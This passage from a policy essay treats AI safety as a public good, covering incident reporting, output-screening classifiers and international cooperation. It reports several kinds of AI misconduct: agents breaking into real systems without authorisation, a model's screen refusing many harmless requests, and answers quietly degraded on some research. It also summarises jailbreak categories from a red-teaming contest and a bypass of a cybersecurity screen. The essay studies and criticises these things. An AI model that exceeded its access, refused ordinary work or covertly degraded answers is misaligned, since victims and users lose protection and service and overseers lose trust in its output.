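A closer match would be a channel for individual engineers and testers, who may notice a problem that their company has overlooked or would prefer to ignore. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, so having several channels would not be unusual. The companies would have to promise not to punish staff for using them, and somebody would have to check that reports didn't reveal passwords or unrepaired faults.

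### The SAFE proposal

The most detailed attempt to copy aviation came a few weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia had launched the alliance on 27 July to share security tools, and it grew from about two dozen members at launch to more than 120 a week later. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the companies whose staff drafted the proposal.

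Members would have to report any incident in which an AI system got into somebody else's computers without authorisation or exposed confidential information, as well as certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes a sensible rule from the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report its agents' attack on a real system even if it had believed they were attacking a simulation.

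Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

| Time limit | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers if their data has credibly been exposed |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

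If OpenAI had been a member of SAFE and the reporting period had started on 21 July, the day it announced the break-in, its confidential report would have been due on 27 July and its public one on 20 August. The announcement might well have counted as the public report, and the full technical report came out only six days after the August deadline. So SAFE might not have changed much for the break-in itself.

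A reporting system could have been more useful for sharing the warning signs. A confidential report in June might have led Anthropic or Google to check whether their own test environments were properly sealed. But OpenAI could only have reported the signs it recognised, and it seems to have missed several.

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, and compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. This mixes up two parts of aviation safety. NASA's analysts work mainly from voluntary written reports, whereas investigators use flight recorders after accidents. SAFE would combine the two by having members submit reports and preserve evidence such as instructions, tool calls and credentials. This evidence would improve the analysis, but it would also leave more material for a court to demand. NASA, by contrast, destroys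 the original reports, partly so that nobody can trace them.

### Who would belong, and what would they publish?

The draft invites model developers, businesses that use AI, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers to take part. According to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, no single company or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation took over governance of the whole alliance on 2 September. That removes one worry about conflicts of interest, since Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies whose failures SAFE would study.

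SAFE has a large gap as a source of data because the companies with the most to report have not joined. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all still outside the alliance in October 2026, according to Tech.eu. These are the four companies that had admitted their AI had hacked others. However, Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" against the proposal.

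The alliance is also a club in the economic sense, because it controls who can join. Weatherford said in October that hundreds of companies were waiting to be vetted, and that there were some organisations "you may not want to be part of this". Some vetting is clearly necessary to keep attackers out, but this doesn't justify withholding the finished lessons from outsiders.

The Linux Foundation says that SAFE "could" publish ready-made tests, detection rules and advice on responding to incidents, "where appropriate". These would be useful public goods, but the wording does not oblige SAFE to publish them. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so it was a proposal, not yet a working system.

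### No public institution and no immunity

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official and a pilot, once reported himself to NASA for mistakenly flying into restricted airspace. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he argues that he was willing to do so because NASA is a public body with no commercial interest and no power to punish, and that SAFE has no equivalent. The SAFE draft would let governments take part only as "non-controlling observers" and gives no role to any international public institution.

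He thinks this matters because whoever runs the system will decide what counts as an incident and which evidence is worth keeping. His precedent is the internet's system of names and addresses. The US government began handing coordination of that system to a private body in 1998, but on his account the arrangement didn't gain international legitimacy until 2016. He wants public institutions such as the OECD involved in SAFE from the start, helping to design the categories and distribute the lessons, but he doesn't want governments to take it over or see confidential reports.

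The alliance could reply that the Linux Foundation is neutral enough, and that a private group published a draft eight days after its launch. Accascina concedes that industry works faster. But a neutral host doesn't determine who makes the decisions. If the members mostly sell security products and cloud services, they will probably notice stolen credentials sooner than a chatbot that harms its users, even if everyone acts in good faith.

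The other objection is that SAFE gives companies no legal protection in return for disclosing incidents. Axios reports that the alliance is counting on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats. That habit may not carry over, because a company that warns others about a criminal gang is usually a victim or a bystander, while a company that reports its own agent is admitting fault.

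Flores raises this objection in a comment on Accascina's article, and doubts that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity after so many failures. He also points out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft whether or not the pilots report anything, but nobody outside an AI company has an equivalent view of its systems. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". This is true, but the benefit would be modest, because a record without the main developers would contain little about the most advanced models.

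A reporting system does not need to give companies full immunity. Lawmakers could protect the confidential report from use in court, while leaving victims free to sue and to demand the original logs. A company would then be no worse off for having reported, and victims would lose no evidence that existed before the report. Lawmakers could also penalize companies that fail to report. Neither measure would remove the fear of bad publicity, but they would address the causes McGregor identifies that the law can change.

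### When a club's secrets benefit outsiders

Confidentiality can help produce a public good, as it does in aviation. NASA gets candid reports because it keeps the names secret, and it publishes what the reports have in common so that pilots everywhere benefit. Accascina's rule for SAFE is "reports confidential, lessons public", with exceptions only if they are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. A company could correct mistakes in what SAFE published about it and point out specific risks, but could not decide alone whether publication was safe.

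A company that controls publication of its own incident reports will tend to see danger in whatever embarrasses it. It may sincerely believe the danger is real, because almost any description of a failure could conceivably help an attacker. Someone outside the company therefore has to judge whether the fault is still unfixed and how much detail a useful warning needs. Most reports should be published eventually, so the reviewer would usually decide only when.

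The lesson also has to reach people who can use it. A rule that a small company can load into its monitoring software is more useful to it than a hundred pages of analysis. If SAFE published such rules promptly, non-members would benefit even though they never saw the reports. If only members received them, SAFE would be a club good, and a company it rejected could go on repeating a mistake that members had already learned to avoid.

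Governments may build their own reporting system. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small, voluntary pilot in which countries would agree on incident categories and then explore how to exchange information securely. In CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, he says that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models run into failures and near misses too. These users can't supply a developer's logs, but they can report what happened to them without the developer's permission. Their reports would be especially useful for harms that a security-only record leaves out.

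## Is output screening a public good?

Output screening can protect people who never use AI, and nobody could withhold that protection from them. The screens themselves are partly public and partly private. Anyone can download some, a few companies share others privately, and each developer has to pay for the computing its own screen uses.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a screen that blocked almost every question about biology. It narrowed the screen in August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how. Staff rewrote the screen's "constitution", the written rules for what to block and allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then retrained the screen's classifier on new examples that matched the rules. If the classifier's score for a request or an answer passes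 the threshold, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker at biology.

Output screening often covers the request too, because some answers look harmless until one reads the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that having one classifier read the request and the answer together cut successful attempts to get past the screen by more than half, but needed 50% more computing.

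Developers reduce the compute needed for screening by starting with a simple check. Anthropic uses a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers a model produces internally as it writes, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version for Google's models with two thresholds. The system lets through exchanges that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which takes more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on Anthropic's system, reports that checking in stages takes a fortieth of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on every exchange.

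### Missed dangers and false alarms

Changing a classifier's threshold can reduce missed dangers only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse, but a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error for two versions of its screen against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | 0.38% | 0.05% |
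| **Extra computing** | 23.7% | About 1% |
| **Attack tests** | 4.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without the screen | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |

The last row contains two different measures, so it doesn't show how much the screen improved. Neither is the screen's miss rate in ordinary use, which is hard to measure because a developer seldom hears about dangerous answers that the screen missed.

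Even when a screen blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose a model gets ten million harmless requests a day and 100 dangerous ones. A screen that catches 95% of the dangerous requests would block 95 of them, along with 5,000 harmless ones. This is a good reason to send a blocked user to a weaker model instead of treating them as a suspect.

False alarms affect specialists most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the screen wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam, but 26% of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

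Fable 5 shows how much very cautious screening can limit a model's usefulness. Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that it knew were probably harmless, because some dangerous ones look much the same. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, the safeguards lowered the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. Screening can therefore make evaluation harder. Scores with the safeguards on are a poor measure of what the model can do, but the public can't use the version without them.

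The August update sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Anthropic says it checked that the narrower biology screen still generally catches dangerous requests, but it gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety, or by how much.

### Which parts can others use?

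| Part of a screen | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can its owner shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published rules and released classifiers** | No | Not after release | Public good |
| **Privately shared classifiers and lists of illegal images** | No | Yes | Club good |
| **Computing and reviewers' time** | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| **Safety of third parties** | No | No | Public good |

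In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check whether a text breaks a written policy. A website that uses them can change its rules by editing the policy, without training a new classifier. The licence lets anyone use and alter the models, so OpenAI can't take them back.

By at least one measure, OpenAI kept a better screening tool for itself than the ones it released for free. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger free model managed this 46.3% of the time and OpenAI's internal version 52.2%. On two easier tests they were about equal. According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat the free models, so companies with enough labelled data have an advantage. OpenAI gave the free models no extra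 training data on biology or cybersecurity, so they are probably more useful to a website moderating comments than to a developer worried about bioweapons.

OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST, a non-profit for shared safety tools. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded ROOST with $27 million. In ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025), OpenAI says safety tools should be "available for all to study, modify and reuse". ROOST tested the models, helped write the instructions and set up a community for their users. A small company with no safety team may need this help as much as it needs the models.

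Screening with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, takes the least compute but is the hardest kind of screening to share. A probe trained on Claude's activations would be useless in Gemini, whose activations encode information differently. Anthropic has published the method, but every other developer must train its own probe.

### The nuclear classifier

In some subjects a developer isn't allowed to know exactly what it should block. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation is about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. The list left out enough secret detail that a private company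 was allowed to see it.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It couldn't show the NNSA its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on invented ones, and the agency checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones.

The second result is weaker than it sounds. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were just over 300 test prompts. Anthropic gives an overall accuracy of 96.2%, which implies that only about 80 of the prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80. In real use, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system that looked at several flagged conversations together identified these as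 harmless.

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. This makes the classifier a club good. Another company could use the approach without leaving less for Anthropic, but it would need the cooperation of the NNSA, a US government agency that is unlikely to work with a Chinese developer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the sensitivity of nuclear information adds to the uncertainty about which safeguards to build, and a developer outside the club would face even more of that uncertainty.

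### Lists of illegal images

Technology companies were sharing screening tools long before chatbots. When someone identifies an illegal picture, software can calculate a hash, a short code that stands for the file. Other companies compare the hash with those of files on their own systems. Some kinds of hash still match after small changes to the picture, such as resizing. The companies don't have to exchange the pictures, which may be illegal to possess, and fewer people have to look at them.

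The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplies its member companies with a list of this kind for images of child sexual abuse. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs another for terrorist material. Both lists improve as more companies contribute. They are non-rival, but outsiders can't use them, so they are club goods.

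A hash list matches only material that somebody has already found. An AI company can use one to remove illegal pictures from its training data or to check what users upload. It won't match a picture the model has just made, and it is little use for dangerous instructions, which a model can word differently every time, so the company needs a classifier to screen for both.

### The cost of running the checks

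Running a classifier takes computing power, even if the classifier itself is free. Maginative reports that OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning in some recent launches. Anthropic reports 1% for its two-stage screen, though the two figures may not cover the same work. Checks also take time. OpenAI sometimes lets an answer begin while the check is still running and steps in if it finds a problem. This spares users a delay, but they may see part of a dangerous answer first.

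False alarms also cost developers business. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. The developer bears that loss, while much of the benefit of its caution goes to people who will never be its customers.

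Only some of that benefit is global. A screen that blocks help with making a pandemic virus protects everyone, but one that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm mainly protects the user and people close to them.

### What one provider without a screen can do

Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models. Nine of them block 95% of dangerous requests and the tenth blocks none. If the people making these requests split evenly across the ten, the screens stop 85.5% of the requests. If they all go to the tenth company, the screens stop none.

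| | Requests spread evenly | Everyone uses the weakest screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Nine block 95%, the tenth blocks none** | 85.5% blocked | 0% blocked |
| **The nine improve to 99%** | 89.1% blocked | 0% blocked |
| **The nine stay at 95%, the tenth starts blocking 50%** | 90.5% blocked | 50% blocked |

When requests spread evenly across companies, every company's screen adds to the total protection, as in a summation good. Protection becomes a weakest-link good when everyone looks for the weakest screen, because it is then only as strong as that screen. In both cases, a mediocre screen at the tenth company in this example adds more protection than better screens at the other nine.

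Real users fall somewhere in between. A professional criminal will probably try several models, while someone acting on impulse may give up after one refusal. Nobody knows how many users of each kind there are, so it is hard to say how close protection comes to being a weakest-link good.

Real models also differ in ability, and the tenth company matters only if its model is good enough for the task. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity screen and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration. These included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot,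 and one of Anthropic's own small models.

Anthropic wanted to show that the bypass had given away little, a conclusion it had an obvious interest in. But if that conclusion is right, blocking the technique on Fable 5 stops only people who don't try another model. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms in routine coding.

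The company is now drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily people can find it

The score on the first of these depends on other companies' products. A gap in Fable 5's screen would become more serious, even if the gap itself didn't change, if every rival with a similar model closed the gap in its own screen.

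Biology was different, at least when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic said the model could give malicious users abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If so, users it blocked had no other company to turn to, and Anthropic's screen alone could protect everyone until another developer released an equally capable model without a screen.

### How long does a screen protect?

Users can remove the screen from an open-weight model, so such a model can have the same effect as the tenth company even if its developer is careful. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model that scored highest on its index of general ability and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. When Epoch required the open-weight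 model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Companies that build closed models also don't always release their best ones.

A screen could stay useful for longer than four months, or for less time, because the index averages many skills and a dangerous one may spread sooner or later than the rest. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. No equally good figure exists for biology, where screening may matter most. The gap could also widen or close, since it depends on what a few companies decide to release.

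A closed model's screen also keeps some of its value once an open-weight model catches up, because running a very large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, and many people will keep using the chatbot they already have. But someone determined and well funded can switch to the open-weight model, so the screen no longer stops them, at least for tasks both models can do.

Even a few months' delay can be useful if people spend it preparing for the ability to become widely available. Anthropic gave some organisations early access to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Later open-weight models can't help anyone exploit the vulnerabilities these organisations repair. It is less clear how to use a delay in biology, because a population can't be patched the way software can.

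### Does publishing a screen help attackers?

Someone who has a copy of a screen can privately study what it misses. A published screen might therefore protect the public less well than a secret one, even though more companies can use it.

One reply is that a developer can publish part of its screen and withhold the rest. OpenAI released a model that reads policies but kept its internal version private. A company that downloads the released model can add its own rules and examples, so someone who has studied the public copy won't know exactly what that company's screen does. Companies that all use the free version unchanged are more exposed, because an attacker might be able to exploit one weakness against all of them.

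A screen is also rarely the only defence. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, screens what gets past the refusals, and looks for misuse afterwards. Someone who evades the classifier can still be refused by the model or detected later.

However, outsiders can't check a screen that is kept secret. Anthropic says that researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". That is reassuring, but the public can't verify it. A sensible compromise is to publish general methods, ordinary moderation tools and error rates, and to share the most sensitive classifiers only with vetted companies and testers.

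### Who decides what to block?

Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany and lawful in the United States. Some governments want to block insults to religion or criticism of themselves. One government may therefore think a tool that removes such material protects people, while another thinks it censors them. Sharing the tool makes the disagreement worse, because whoever controls a shared list can block something on many companies' services at once. Hash lists are especially open to this abuse because nobody can tell from a hash what the picture shows.

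People can disagree about a screen even when it has nothing to do with politics. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would secretly limit Claude's help with some kinds of AI research, citing the risk of AI systems improving themselves. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals, and he records that the company backed down after widespread outrage (Willison, 2026). The secrecy seems to have been much of the problem, because a researcher who gets a subtly worse answer may never find out, and so may not know to argue or go elsewhere as they could after an open refusal.

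One response to the disagreement is to share the tool without the rules. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, calls this "bring-your-own-policy". A German website and an American one can run the same classifier with different instructions. Countries then don't have to agree on what to block, but censorship also becomes easier, because a government can use the same classifier to find its critics. The classifier is still a public good in the economic sense, whether or not people use it well.

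Sharing a short list of rules avoids much of this. Almost every country has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and images of child sexual abuse are illegal in most of the world. The benefit of screening is also most global for weapons that could kill people in many countries. But a screen for insults to a king benefits at most the country that wants it, so other countries have little reason to help supply it.

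Even a short list would leave arguments about where to draw the line. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against, and researchers developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, from snake venom. Anthropic's narrower biology screen still sends questions about virology and toxicology to a weaker model, so a vaccine researcher and a bioterrorist may get the same treatment. The company plans to give verified researchers more access, but somebody has to decide whose credentials count, and getting verified will be easier for a scientist at a famous university than for one at a small, little-known laboratory.

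The keepers of a shared list could reduce the risk of censorship by publishing its categories, letting independent reviewers inspect the entries and giving people a way to appeal. A member company could refuse an entry that falls outside the agreed categories. None of this requires making the list public.

Vetting makes it safer to share a screen, but it may exclude the companies whose screens most need improving. A developer with no safety team, or one in a country the US government distrusts, is less likely to pass. The club could offer these companies a simpler screen that reveals fewer secrets, or test their models for them, but it can do little about a company that doesn't want a screen.

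## Do the benefits reach every country?

If the chance of a worldwide AI accident falls, people in every country are safer, even where the government has done nothing about AI. But a test suite helps a country only if somebody there can run it, which takes computers, trained staff and questions in a language people there speak. Similarly, a hospital in Laos benefits from an incident record only if somebody reads a relevant entry, realises that the hospital uses a similar system, and changes something.

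Offering something to everyone doesn't make it a public good. *Can covid-19 vaccines be global public goods?* (BMJ, 2021) gives the example of a food bank, which may feed everyone who comes but could still turn people away. Published safety tests don't run out as food does, but few people have the skills to use them, so a free test may be global only in that every country could benefit in principle.

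### Seven apps in twelve languages

Some of the best evidence on uneven protection comes from a contest that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held in January 2026. More than 80 testers, including computer scientists, security specialists and linguists, took part from 14 Asia-Pacific countries. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), they had three hours to attack seven simulated apps in English and the same seven in a regional language. The contest covered twelve regional languages because Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore all tested Malay.

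The apps, which included a vending machine and a coding assistant, each held a secret code, and testers scored points by getting an app to reveal its code. The apps ran on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording that hides what the user wants** | 48.15% | 58.90% |
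| **Odd spellings and encodings** | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| **Politeness, authority or local custom** | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| **Requests disguised as technical tasks** | 46.28% | 47.25% |

IMDA concludes that the apps were more vulnerable in regional languages to most types of attack. This was true of three of the four types, though the difference for disguised tasks was only one point. The fourth type, appeals to politeness or authority, worked better in English. The large gap was in odd spellings, which succeeded more than twice as often in regional languages.

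These figures are rough. Each country sent only about five people, and they may have learned tricks in one language that helped them in the other. Some of the apps were also designed to be easy targets (one had instructions that security was not a concern), so the rates are only weak evidence of how well the most advanced models protect anyone.

The testers' observations matter more for sharing. The Vietnamese team found a weakness that let them finish the easy tasks within 30 minutes, but the same approach worked much less well on apps in other languages, such as Malay. The Singaporean team found that colloquial Malay got secrets out more easily than formal Malay translated from English. A developer that simply translated its English test would therefore have overestimated the Malay app's safety.

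IMDA recommends training and testing each language separately, with native speakers involved. This is expensive, and a Khmer test has far fewer potential users to share the cost than an English one. A Khmer test would be as non-rival as any other, but nobody can benefit from it until someone builds it.

A safety gap in one language can also endanger people who don't speak it. Someone whose request is refused in English can translate it with software and try again. IMDA cites earlier work in which researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards using languages with little training data. For dangers that cross borders, screening is therefore partly a weakest-link good across languages as well as across companies. Americans have a selfish reason to want a good Khmer screen for biological weapons, but much less reason to pay for one that stops a Cambodian clinic's chatbot from leaking patients' records.

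Participants in an earlier Singapore contest, in late 2024, looked for biased answers from four models. Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that 86.1% of the incidents took only one prompt. The 70% figure doesn't by itself show that the models were more biased in regional languages, because it depends on how much testing each language received.

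### Where the testers and the records are

Few countries have a working AI safety institute. Of the 14 countries in the 2026 contest, only Japan, Singapore and South Korea were listed as participants in the international network's third joint exercise. Kenya was the only African country listed, and there were none from Latin America or South Asia. A country can have a testing body without taking part. China, for example, has the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose staff helped write the World Internet Conference report on 24 countries' readiness.

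That report found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The 24 are not a random sample. I can only guess about the other 170 or so, but countries with little public information on AI policy are harder to assess and unlikely to be further ahead.

Incident collections probably have a similar bias, since those built from public submissions and news reports should record more incidents from countries where many reporters cover AI. A collection may have few entries from Laos because AI seldom fails there or because nobody writes about the failures. A developer that uses the collection to decide which faults to repair first will tend to start with those that affect people in well-covered countries.

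Even a rich country may depend on evidence held abroad. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI, an American company, had the agent's logs.

### Safety work that also helps a rival

Governments have reasons of their own to keep safety work at home. Some of it makes AI systems more capable, and some of it shows where a country's systems are weak. Blomquist and colleagues sort the work by whether one can separate it from gains in capability:

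- **Separable:** tools that detect harmful content or discrimination; testing protocols and evaluation frameworks; incident procedures and documentation standards; transparency tools for auditing and explaining what AI does; shutdown mechanisms and access controls.
- **Hard to separate:** technical research on alignment; evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning; improvements in reliability; and scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided.

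Evaluations appear in both groups, and I think the dividing line is in slightly the wrong place. It should depend on whether a developer could train on the test and get a more dangerous model. An AI agent can practise breaking into UK AISI's simulated company network, and software can check whether it succeeded, so a developer could use such a network for reinforcement learning and end up with a better attacker. Training a model on a list of requests it ought to refuse mostly teaches it to refuse them, so a government could reasonably publish the list and keep the network to itself.

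Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is also hard to classify. Blomquist and colleagues recommend treating interpretability tools as separable, but they also use interpretability as their example of safety work that might enable riskier applications. Which description fits depends on the tool. A probe that flags questions about nerve agents does almost nothing to improve the model it monitors. A tool that finds which part of a model makes it refuse such questions would help a developer strengthen the refusals, but it would also help anyone with an open-weight copy remove them.

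So the list is a starting point, and somebody still has to review each tool. This is harder between rivals because the safety label can be abused. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", or describing advances in capability as safety work. Conversely, a government that wants to share nothing can claim that every safety tool is a military secret.

Security weaknesses are a simpler reason not to publish. IMDA could publish successful attacks word for word because the apps were simulations. If the testers had broken into a ministry's real benefits system, the ministry would have wanted to fix it before anyone published the method.

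Blomquist and colleagues compare the competition between states to a prisoner's dilemma. Two rival states would be better off if both put safety first, but each fears that the other will spend on capability instead. They suggest that countries with advanced AI and no stake in the rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", though they concede that the rivals currently have the most advanced AI. Singapore already does some of this. Its contest had Chinese, Japanese and South Korean testers and used a Google model, but it dealt with chatbots that leak information, a problem on which governments can cooperate without giving away much.

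### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they announced another round of dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese account, matches the White House fact sheet on both points. The fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), calls AI "Super Intelligence".

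The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

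Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most specific result, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. That agreement may prove important, but it doesn't cover incidents or testing. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. Before then, the two countries had publicly agreed to create a channel and to talk about testing, but had not announced any alert sent through the channel or any joint test.

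Creating the channel is easier than putting it to use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own leading AI companies report serious incidents, because it can't share incidents it doesn't know about. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it.

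The choice of threshold would make a large difference. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources without permission, which would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met that threshold, in which case Beijing would have learned of it only from the news.

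Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be about as much as relations between the two countries allow. He seems right about joint work on capable models. Warning a rival that an agent has escaped reveals much less than joint work does, though it still means admitting a failure.

If the US-China channel stops a disaster, everyone benefits. But the warnings are a club good, because only the two governments receive them. Nothing announced so far would require either government to tell Brazil, for example, that an American or Chinese AI agent was inside a Brazilian hospital's computers. Singapore's proposed pilot, which is open to any interested country, would suit Brazil better than the channel if the big developers' home countries joined it.

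### The case against treating every country alike

A few countries build the most advanced AI, but an accident could harm people anywhere. If a treaty defined AI safety as a global public good and required the same effort from every country, Malawi would have to help reduce a risk it had no part in creating. Blomquist and colleagues trace this objection to climate politics. According to a book they quote, the global North has used more than three times its share of the atmosphere, while the poorest tenth of the world's people have contributed less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions. Critics of climate agreements argue that talk of a common good helped powerful states impose uniform duties for a problem they had mostly caused.

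Critics also object to who writes the rules. In September 2026 the UN Security Council discussed AI with the heads of leading AI companies. Writing in IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD complains that, apart from member states' own representatives, nobody from the global South or civil society spoke, and that the meeting left out AI's effects on work and inequality. The two complaints are connected because the people who take part in these discussions decide what "safety" covers. A group of American executives and security officials will probably think of tests for biological weapons before tests of whether a lending model treats street traders fairly.

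Poorer countries may also fear that safety requirements will delay their use of AI, much as they feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. Blomquist and colleagues don't think a developing country's government can accept the reply that safe AI will eventually make everyone richer, because it risks missing the early benefits and having no say in the rules.

Nivedita Saksena criticizes the public-goods frame itself. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people called for the vaccine to be a global public good. Saksena accepted that the phrase was useful for demanding worldwide access, but argued that it left out the inequalities between the global North and South that kept people from getting the vaccine. The frame starts from market failure, so it makes governments responsible for filling the gaps that private companies leave. It doesn't explain why some countries could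 buy doses early while others had to wait for donations.

The mathematics supports her, because Samuelson's condition adds up what people would pay, and poor people can pay less. Suppose users would pay $20 million for a new English test, while people in Cambodia, who have less money, would pay $1 million for a Khmer test that would prevent just as much harm. If each test costs $5 million, only the English one meets the condition. An economist could give extra weight to benefits that go to the poor, but that weight comes from a view about fairness rather than from the definition of a public good.

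### Sharing the work unequally

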